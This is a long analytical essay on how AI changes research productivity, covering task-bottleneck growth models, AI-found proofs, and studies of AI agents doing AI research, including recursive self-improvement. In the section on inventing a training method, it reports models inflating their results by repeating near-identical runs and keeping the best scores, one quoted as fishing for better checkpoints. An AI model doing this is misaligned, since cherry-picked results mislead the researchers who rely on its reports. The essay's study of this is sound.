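More recent work on AI progress tries to separate the effect of computing from the effect of better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training computing) + b

where k is the gain from more computing and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA language models, each family trained with one recipe.

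Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and b by about 0.30. With k at 0.168, that rise in b cuts the computing needed to reach a given capability by a factor of six each year. On these central estimates, better methods account for slightly more than half of the progress and additional computing for the rest. However, the estimated yearly reduction ranges from none to fiftyfold, mainly because k is so uncertain. Estimating k from LLaMA 2 gives a factor of 4, while LLaMA 3.1 gives a factor of 20.

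The equation also makes the problem with benchmark scores more precise. Growth economists would count a rise in b as new ideas, because any laboratory can use a better method, but Besiroglu and colleagues count the whole rise in capability as new ideas.

Even b reflects more than algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the measured gain may come from better training data, and that some methods help only at large scale. In one set of experiments it describes, replacing an older network design with a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. When gains grow with scale in this way, a laboratory that keeps the same method but buys more computers will appear to have improved its algorithms. The gain can't be divided quite correctly between algorithms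 and computing, because each makes the other more valuable.

Anthropic puts more weight on algorithms when describing its own models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. In a statement that appears in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Outsiders had generally guessed higher, though the largest models may have used more than 10^26.

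This weakens the case for computing as research capital in the final training run. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing, and Kaplan still regards computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model of AI research with exponents of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on computing for experiments. This gives a capital share of 45 per cent, just above the top of the range from computer vision. Besiroglu and colleagues counted only the final training run of each model. Leaving out trial runs does not distort the estimates if those runs take a constant fraction of total computing, but a laboratory that gets better models from smaller final runs has probably moved much of its computing into experiments.

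## How slow tasks limit the gain from fast ones

Besiroglu and colleagues multiply equipment and scientists together in their knowledge production function, which sets the elasticity of substitution between the two at one. With enough computers, a fixed group of scientists could then produce ideas at any speed. Other economists doubt that research works like this. They divide it into many tasks, let AI do some of them, and assume that the slow tasks hold back the fast ones.

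### Three quantities and one equation

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models how much progress a laboratory can make with a fixed budget, on anything from one protein's structure to the productivity of a whole economy. In the model, people can do every task, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some of them. A laboratory uses a machine only where it is cheaper than a person for the same work.

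The answer depends on three quantities:

- m is the share of tasks that machines do.
- c is the cost of a unit of work, written c_M for machines and c_H for people. Better AI lowers c_M.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The lower it is, the stronger the bottlenecks.

If D is the research budget and k measures how easy progress is at the current state of knowledge, then

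growth rate = k × D ÷ [m × c_M^(1−σ) + (1 − m) × c_H^(1−σ)]^(1÷(1−σ))

The expression in square brackets is a kind of average cost, in which expensive tasks count for more than cheap ones when σ is below one. Benjamin Jones mostly uses σ = 1/2, which he writes as the equivalent θ = −1. The powers inside the bracket then become square roots, and the result is squared.

Suppose machines do half the tasks at a quarter of the human cost. If the human cost is 1, the bracket is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and its square is about 0.56, compared with 1 for a laboratory without machines. Machines therefore raise progress per dollar by 78 per cent. This laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines, which is roughly the share of research spending in rich countries that doesn't go on labour.

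The cost c_M is itself an average that gives the most weight to the tasks machines do worst. If AI became 100 times as productive at half of its tasks and didn't improve at the other half, its average productivity would rise only 3.3-fold. A model that scores very high on some benchmarks and poorly on others is therefore worth much less to a laboratory than its mean score suggests.

### The marginal returns to intelligence

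Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being cleverer helps with a given task. In Benjamin Jones's equation, a small percentage increase in machines' productivity speeds up progress by that percentage multiplied by the machines' share of spending. In the example, a 1 per cent increase speeds up progress by about a third of 1 per cent.

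The return then falls as the machines improve, because a laboratory spends less on tasks that have become cheap. Spending on machines falls to 14 per cent of the budget after a tenfold improvement and to 5 per cent after a hundredfold improvement. Further gains in intelligence are therefore worth little unless AI also takes over more tasks.

The table shows how many times faster progress becomes in the same laboratory with the budget unchanged. Benjamin Jones gives the figures 2.25, 4 and 225, and the others follow from his equation.

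| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Machines as productive as now | Ten times as productive | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | No limit |

If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do but took over no new ones, progress would be only slightly more than twice as fast. Even this overstates AI's effect, because much of the machine budget goes to things like telescopes and buildings. If AI did half of the machine tasks and became infinitely good at them, progress would speed up by 44 per cent.

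Some writers define transformative AI as AI that makes growth about ten times as fast, as the industrial revolution did. With σ at one half, AI can't do this, however intelligent it is, until it has taken over slightly more than half of the tasks that researchers now do. Amodei's imagined "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would therefore fall short of a tenfold acceleration if most human research tasks can't be done inside a computer.

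Even so, the gain could matter a great deal. Benjamin Jones points out that productivity growth of 2.6 per cent a year instead of 1.8 would make people about 50 times as rich in 150 years. That increase in growth is almost exactly the 44 per cent acceleration above. But the table shows only the initial effect, which fades if ideas get harder to find.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

The best evidence Benjamin Jones offers for the value of σ is a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, covering hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found σ below one in every field, with a median of about one half. However, they estimated it from differences between the people on a team, not between people and machines. If a team is held back by its weakest member, that is evidence that the parts of research depend on each other, but it doesn't show how a laboratory would adapt if half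 of its tasks became free.

He also says that his computer can do a matrix inversion in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. Charles Jones uses the same example and adds that people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a task's small share of research costs would limit the gain just as a low elasticity would. If σ were one and matrix inversion made up 1 per cent of research costs, a millionfold improvement in it would speed up research by only 15 per cent. Telling the two explanations apart would require a task that took up much of researchers' budgets before machines became vastly better at it.

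In his San Francisco Fed talk *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones (2026) compares research to walking down a corridor of closed doors. GNoME, a Google DeepMind program, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as were already known, which is like labeling many doors at once. But someone still has to make each material and find a use for it, and laboratory testing is often the slowest part of that work.

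He doesn't calibrate the equation fully for any field, but he comes closest for machine learning. There he uses PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 research papers broken into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system completed 21 per cent of the tasks, and he suggests using that figure for the share that AI can take over. If people did the other 79 per cent and AI did its share at no cost, replication per dollar would be 1.6 times what people could do alone. The 21 per cent figure is for models from early 2025, so the share today is surely higher. Replicating a paper also leaves out the work of deciding what to study.

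### Four stages multiplied together

In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues divide research into only four stages, and combine them differently. They start from Romer's equation and split researchers' productivity into a product:

ω = α × β × γ × δ

Here α is the chance that a team comes up with a question in a given period, β measures how productive the team is at finding an idea that might answer it, γ is the chance that a proposed design works, and δ is the number of tests each scientist can run. In drug discovery, the question might be how to block a faulty protein, the idea might be a class of molecules that could block it, and the design might be one particular molecule.

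AI can help at any stage of research. Ludwig and Mullainathan, for example, used an algorithm to generate questions about why judges detain some defendants before trial. The algorithm altered mug shots until it predicted that a judge would release the defendant. People then compared the original and altered pictures and named the differences, which included how well groomed and how "full-faced" the defendant was. Few researchers would have thought to study the fullness of a defendant's face.

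Because the four terms multiply, doubling any one of them doubles output per scientist, however bad the other three are. Agrawal and colleagues write at length about bottlenecks, but their formula hardly contains any. A team with hopelessly slow tests gains just as much, in proportion, from better designs as a team with fast ones. (There is one limit, since α is a probability. A team that already finds a question in 80 per cent of periods can gain at most a quarter by improving at that.)

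The alternative is to let the stages hold each other back. If four equal stages combine with an elasticity of substitution of one half, output is the harmonic mean of their speeds:

output = 4 ÷ (1/α + 1/β + 1/γ + 1/δ)

With every speed at 1, output is 1. Doubling one speed raises output to 4 ÷ 3.5, a gain of 14 per cent, and making one infinitely fast raises it to 4 ÷ 3, a gain of 33 per cent. If the laboratory could move money and staff out of the faster stage, it would gain 16 per cent from the doubling and 78 per cent from the infinite speed, still far less than under the product formula.

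The product is easier to defend as a description of many teams over many years. When the chance that a design works doubles, a team needs half as many tests and so half as many testers. Its output doesn't change, because it still has the same number of questions and ideas. Output per scientist doubles only if the spare testers leave and form a second team that is equally good at asking questions. Chemists who run assays can't always do that, at least not quickly.

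### Scientists who know how to use AI

Agrawal and colleagues also claim that improvements in AI raise productivity more when a larger share of scientists are expert in using it. They base this on a companion model in which all scientists know their field but only the AI experts can use the tools. In the model, technical progress widens the range of tasks on which AI is useful.

A simple version of the model shows why the share of experts matters. Suppose research needs equal amounts of every task, and experts work twice as fast as ordinary scientists on tasks where AI is useful. Now suppose AI goes from being useful for 20 per cent of tasks to 50 per cent. If a tenth of scientists are experts, output doesn't change, because they were already spending all their time on AI tasks. If half are experts, many had been doing other work because there were too few AI tasks to occupy them. They can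 now move to the newly opened tasks, which raises output by 20 per cent.

The contrast is less stark in the companion model, but the logic is the same. Experts' wages also rise relative to everyone else's, and training more experts narrows that gap while raising output. This result is theoretical, and Agrawal and colleagues don't measure the share of experts in any field. It also depends on the tools being hard to use. If AI systems become able to run a whole project from a request in plain English, expertise in AI may stop being scarce.

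### The assumption about human judgement

Agrawal and colleagues use "judgement" to mean roughly the ability to see what matters, both in the facts and among the possibilities. They find that it is needed at every stage of research in every field they discuss, which is why they assume it will stay hard to replace for about ten years.

Agrawal and colleagues' own evidence on timing is not very comforting. They cite the ARC puzzles, in which a solver must work out the rule behind a grid pattern from a few examples. Leading models struggled to exceed 9 per cent in early 2024, but OpenAI's o3 had reached 87.5 per cent by the end of that year. On a harder version released in 2025, models at first scored in the low single digits. By January 2026 the best systems had reached 54.2 per cent, against 60 per cent for an individual person. Agrawal and colleagues expected the gap to narrow further but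 to persist across the wide range of domains where human judgement excels.

Agrawal and colleagues reserve for people the job of ranking the designs that an AI system proposes, but results from later in 2026 already count against this. In protein experiments at Anthropic, Claude's first choices bound to their targets nearly twice as often as its designs in general, although people had chosen the targets. In mathematics, Agrawal and colleagues want a person to verify that a proof strategy is sound, yet they also describe how the program Lean checks finished proofs mechanically. People would still supply the strategy and decide which theorems are worth proving. If either job stays out of AI's reach for long, it will probably be choosing the theorems.

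Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to build a model that screens materials for capturing carbon dioxide from air. Critics said the chosen materials had problems binding the gas, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A team member replied that they were trying out methods and had not aimed to identify new materials conclusively.

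So the assumption looks doubtful for choosing among designs and more plausible for choosing problems. But even if some judgement does remain indispensable, the gain from AI could still be large. It depends mostly on how much of researchers' work is judgement. In Benjamin Jones's table, AI can make progress at most 9 times as fast if judgement is half of what researchers now do, and at most 225 times as fast if it is a tenth.

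### Weak links in the whole economy

Growth economists apply the same reasoning to everything an economy produces. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that as automated goods become cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, so growth comes to depend on the sectors that are hard to improve. Bazzichi and colleagues cite the paper for this limit. But the three economists also found that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

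Charles Jones calculates that output would rise by only 50 per cent if AI did all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, in unlimited quantities. Labour receives about two-thirds of national income, and he assumes that half of that, or a third of the total, pays for cognitive work.

To derive it, let x be the amount of cognitive work and y the amount of everything else, both relative to today, and let s be the share of income that cognitive work earns. With an elasticity of substitution of one half,

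output = 1 ÷ [s ÷ x + (1 − s) ÷ y]

Today x and y are both 1, so output is 1. As x grows without limit, s ÷ x approaches zero and output approaches 1 ÷ (1 − s), which is 1.5 when s is one third. For other elasticities, the limit is [1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(σ÷(1−σ)). With s still at one third, the gain is a little under 20 per cent at a σ of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, and 238 per cent at a σ of 0.75. Automating all software, which is about 2 per cent of the US economy, would add about 2 per cent to output at a σ of one half.

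With the same share and elasticity, Benjamin Jones's laboratory speeds up 2.25-fold rather than 1.5-fold. It no longer needs a third of its budget for machines and spends that money on the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by another 1.5. Charles Jones holds everything else fixed, so the replaced workers in effect produce nothing. If all of them moved to other work and were as productive there as the people already doing it, output would double. Completely automating cognitive work would therefore probably raise output by more than 50 per cent once people have had time to change jobs, though the gain would still be finite.

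### Forty slow years, or an explosion

These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed, but in practice the set keeps growing. Jones and Tonetti argue that automating new tasks has been the main source of growth. By their estimate, at least 87 per cent of US productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had kept improving their machines but had never automated another task.

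They reasonably call their measurement of automation "heroic", because it relies on ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. Their results imply that machines improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that gap shrinks to 0.1 points.

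When Jones and Tonetti run their model forward, growth accelerates, but slowly. According to figures quoted by Agrawal and colleagues, output is 4 per cent above its old trend after 20 years and 19 per cent above it after 40. Jones and Tonetti lowered the 40-year figure to 13 per cent in their late March 2026 version.

The slow pace comes from both the weak links and the rate at which AI removes them. When capital's share of income is stable, each 1 per cent fall in the share of tasks that people do adds 1 ÷ (1 − σ) per cent to output per person, or 1.43 per cent if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti start with this share of tasks falling by 1.7 per cent a year, which adds 2.4 percentage points to growth. With the same weak links, a fall of 10 per cent a year would add about 14 points.

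In another simulation, Jones and Tonetti suppose that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a per cent a year.

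Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that explosive growth can arrive much sooner. Their model has two feedback loops, in which better technology in one research sector speeds up research in others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough.

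Fully automating research would not be enough by itself to make growth accelerate. Suppose that software does all the research on software, so that doubling its efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. In Charles Jones's knowledge production function, the number of researchers S then rises in proportion to the idea stock A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^φ. Growth accelerates if φ is above zero, as in the chip industry, and slows down if φ is below zero, as in the US economy as a whole. Higher output also pays for more computers, which can partly offset the slowdown.

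Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take weak links. That seems only half right, since Davidson and colleagues allow for bottlenecks, and Jones and Tonetti's model can also produce explosive growth. The difference between them is how soon AI takes over the last human tasks in research. Jones and Tonetti make ideas out of the same output as everything else, so research automates at the same pace as the whole economy. In effect, software research can't be fully automated until machines can rewire a house or run a kindergarten class, two of their examples of work that people will do for decades. Davidson and colleagues allow software research to be fully automated before the rest of the economy.

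On this point, Davidson and colleagues' model has the more realistic structure, because writing and testing code needs few of the tasks that keep electricians employed. But they assume the full automation of software research rather than derive it. The Bayesian Investor blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) also disputes the timing. It predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Charles Jones allows.

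In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work imply a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, and the figure has been rising.

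## Fields where a computer can check the result: mathematics and AI research

If slow and costly tests hold research back, AI should help most in fields where tests are quick and cheap. Mathematics is close to ideal because Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language, can check a candidate proof on an ordinary computer. AI research is a more mixed case because testing an idea usually means training a model, which requires expensive chips and can take from minutes to months.

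In the model of prioritised search, a laboratory stops when the next candidate's chance of success falls below the cost of a test as a share of the discovery's value. If a test costs 4 per cent of that value, a candidate with one chance in a thousand isn't worth trying. If writing and checking a proof costs a millionth of the theorem's value, the same candidate is worth trying, and 5,000 independent ones would give a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. Even a weak predictor is useful when tests cost so little. Barring bugs, the proof checker Lean also produces no false positives, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by it.

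### Theorems of late 2026

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002, implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the problem exactly. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October, along with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction.

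Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the size of the problem. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the refutation came with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reports that one of its internal models had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. That two companies refuted the hypothesis in the same month suggests luck played a fairly small part. The second refutation also adds much less to the stock of ideas than the first, which is the kind of duplication that growth models allow for.

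People did more of the work in a third case. An internal Anthropic model produced a proof refuting two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). One running time falls from n² to n^1.9992, which saves less than 2 per cent for a billion items, ignoring constants. The result matters because many theorists had believed no such improvement was possible.

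In all three cases, people had posed the problem years earlier and AI found the central idea. Agrawal and colleagues had expected people to keep supplying and verifying the strategy of a proof, and that part of their assumption about human judgement proved wrong within the year. Their more plausible claim, that people will still choose which theorems are worth proving, has hardly been tested, because mathematicians have accumulated well-posed questions for decades and still have plenty. Refutations also create new questions. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and someone now has to work out which of those results still hold.

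These results surely mean that research productivity in parts of mathematics has risen, but the size of the increase is hard to measure. Economists have no unit for theorems, and a simple count would give the Unique Games Conjecture the same weight as a minor lemma. The successes are also a selected sample, because the companies announced the problems their models solved. Without knowing how many they tried, nobody can calculate a success rate like those for protein design.

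The search for elliptic curves of high rank went more slowly. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is roughly the number of independent solutions in fractions from which all the others follow. A computer can easily check that the solutions behind a record are correct and independent. The record was 28 in 2006 and 29 in 2024. *Quanta Magazine*'s *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised it to at least 32 between August and November 2026, using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

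Three steps in four months is much faster than one in 18 years. But mathematicians most want to know whether ranks have a limit, and that is still open. Another record can't settle it, because a curve of rank 33 would show only that any limit is at least 33. Easy checking helps only if some of the candidates are good. Lean could check a proof either way as easily as the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, so the difficulty of checking doesn't explain why AI has settled that conjecture but not the question about ranks.

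### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents contribute to research inside a company that builds them. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long a person would need for them and estimated how often agents finished them without human help. For tasks of two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

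OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents over those months, so the rise doesn't measure capability alone. The figures overstate the improvement if researchers learned what agents are good at, and understate it if they began giving them more ambitious tasks.

Success also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent at writing code to run and serve finished models. The second figure fits poorly with the prediction by Cunningham and colleagues that AI would help most where results are easy to check, because they gave making models run more efficiently as an example. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system as well as pass a speed test, which may be why agents so often needed help.

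The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. But OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

A small randomised trial gives cleaner evidence on augmentation. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the evaluation group METR assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because both groups had AI, the trial measures the gain from using a newer model instead of an older one, on a single task with a clear measure of success.

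### Choosing the next experiment

Neither study shows whether AI can decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates this skill by dividing the work between two roles. A "Researcher", either a person or an AI model, describes an experiment in words. A "Coder", always the same AI model, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The Researcher then decides what to try next.

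The eight tasks included choosing training data and fine-tuning a model, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two of them attempt each task without AI advice, and used the best attempt as the standard. They mainly measured how much computing a Researcher needed to reach a given score. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

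This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the final result, regardless of how much computing a model used, has doubled only about every 15 months both before and since then. The models are getting much quicker at matching an expert's result but only gradually better at surpassing it.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the AI models as predictors, in the search model's sense, by asking them to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. The best models' error is about halfway between the error from simply guessing that the next score will equal the last and the minimum error that random variation allows. A researcher who can predict an experiment's result can skip it and use the computing power for one whose outcome is uncertain.

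Every task had a clear score that took little time to compute, and real research often has no such score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts' level. With so few tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts had also always worked with the score, so the 0.54 figure slightly understates the model's efficiency relative to theirs. Still, a drop of about this size is what one would expect if much of AI's advantage depends on knowing exactly what to improve.

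### Inventing a method

Models did much worse on a harder test. In an experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a new training method. Epoch AI compared their results with a method developed by people, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. That method was published too recently for either model to have seen it. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training down, and Epoch AI credited it with 15 per cent after correcting for this. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

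Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This works because training involves chance. If scores vary randomly around a fixed average, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above it, even when the method is useless. In Lean, by contrast, rechecking a bad proof never makes it pass. A noisy test that takes few resources can therefore be worse than a reliable one that takes slightly more, particularly when the researcher also reports the score.

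The models tested in TasteVal had a related weakness. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was larger than that variation.

The choice of human competitor partly explains why AI beat the experts in one study and failed so badly in the other. TasteVal compared models with the best of a few people who each had 40 hours of computing. Epoch AI compared them with a method that researchers published because it worked, out of all the attempts made around the world. Most human researchers given 3,000 hours of chip time would probably not have matched that method either. Epoch AI's study also covered only one problem, and the two models it tested were older than Opus 5.5.

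The tasks also called for different kinds of idea. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found that none contained a component new to the published literature. The good ones mostly combined known components, as in Weitzman's picture of research. Of the experts' submissions, 72 per cent were also combinations, 20 per cent followed a standard recipe, 8 per cent changed a known component, and none introduced a new one. TasteVal doesn't show that AI is less inventive than people, because its tasks rewarded skilful recombination. Epoch AI, by contrast, started from a strong existing method, for which the easy combinations had presumably already been tried.

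Lack of ideas wasn't the only obstacle. The published method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but both still fell short of it. Astra did best by rebuilding part of the method without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several bad results. Knowing the right candidate is of limited use to a researcher who can't get it to work, and who may wrongly reject a good idea after a single quick test.

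In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The figures above will soon be out of date.

### When AI research would speed itself up

Improvements in AI research have a peculiar consequence, since better AI can then do more AI research. The result could be what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even if the number of people and the amount of computing stay fixed. Their condition for it is that three numbers multiply to more than one:

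(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

Each is an elasticity. The first is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent, where algorithmic efficiency means how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. It equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort, if growth is steady. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the ratio one. (Charles Jones's figures imply a ratio of about 5 for computer chips and one third for the whole US economy.)

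The third number comes from comparing models' scores on a capability index with the computing used to train them. A 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. If one point makes research 15 per cent more productive, that rise adds about 1 per cent to research effort, which adds another 1 per cent to efficiency. Each efficiency gain then leads to another of the same size, and if a point raised productivity by more than 15 per cent, each gain would be larger than the last.

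The feedback loop still amplifies gains below the threshold at which AI would feed its own acceleration. At the 9 per cent per point that engineers' reports imply, a 1 per cent gain leads to a further 0.59 per cent, then 0.34 per cent, and so on, for a total of 2.4 per cent. AI well below the threshold could therefore more than double the long-run effect of hiring more researchers.

The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. In the table, research effort triples each year and only the estimated rate of improvement varies.

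| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is six-fold, and a more recent estimate from Epoch AI is ten-fold. The first would put AI research roughly at the threshold already, and the second would put it past the threshold. That seems too optimistic, because the 9 per cent is based on Anthropic engineers' reports that Claude made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would mean a lower return for the same progress. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

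Spending offers another way to estimate the middle number. If a laboratory divides its budget sensibly, the response of research effort to capability is the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor that Cunningham and colleagues put between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, that share would have to be at least half the budget if the factor is 0.3, and all of it if the factor is 0.15. No AI company publishes the share. The $2,400 a day at OpenAI is about two and a half times the cost of an eight-hour day at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn use for experts. But OpenAI's researchers may earn far more than that, and the budget also has to pay for experiments.

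### Whether computing can replace researchers

Experiments are the most likely bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. AI could supply any number of researchers, but each would have to wait for chips to test an idea.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing. Suppose researchers account for 55 per cent of the cost of AI research and computing for experiments for 45 per cent, in line with the exponents in Tadepalli's model. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by 100 and computing stayed the same, progress would be about 13 times as fast with an elasticity of one. With an elasticity of one half, it would be only 2.2 times as fast, and even an infinite number of researchers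 would barely increase that.

The evidence doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from how AI companies changed their mix of staff and computing as relative prices changed. The two substitute easily for each other in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that allows for useful experiments becoming larger as the best models grow. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They would like companies to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, or at least to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice as much of either.

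OpenAI has since asked its researchers something similar. The median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's computing, or 40 per cent of its headcount, to keep the best coding agents. With Tadepalli's exponents, the loss of computing would cut output by 15 per cent and the loss of people by 24 per cent. This implies that agents raise a team's output by between 17 and 32 per cent, far less than fourfold. That is less than 2 per cent per index point over the rise in capability that Cunningham and colleagues use. The question was hypothetical, and the answers would imply larger gains if people and computing are hard to substitute for each other. But the gap between 2 and 9 per cent shows that the gain per index point, the most important number here, is still very uncertain.

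AI could also ease the bottleneck by choosing better experiments. A Researcher who needs half the computing to reach a result has in effect doubled the supply of chips, so the 2.3-fold gain in TasteVal applies directly to computing, the scarce input. If the same gain held in real AI research, the ceiling of 2.2 would rise to about 5. Thinking for longer may also save experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 reason much more between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient with experimental computing, though this improvement could be due to chance, and the total cost rose by 53 per cent.

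They also put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model of AI progress. The estimated chance that better choice of experiments alone would produce a runaway acceleration rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that a trend from short experiments on one chip holds for the vast parallel experiments that companies run.

An acceleration could also stop early if AI improves only some parts of the process. Suppose training a model involves two procedures that use equal amounts of computing, and AI cuts the computing needed for one to almost nothing but cannot improve the other. Total efficiency doubles, and progress then stalls. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably bring such spurts, mostly in work that a computer can check. Mathematics and software could then advance very quickly while economic growth barely changes.

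## Which questions researchers choose when AI fills gaps in knowledge

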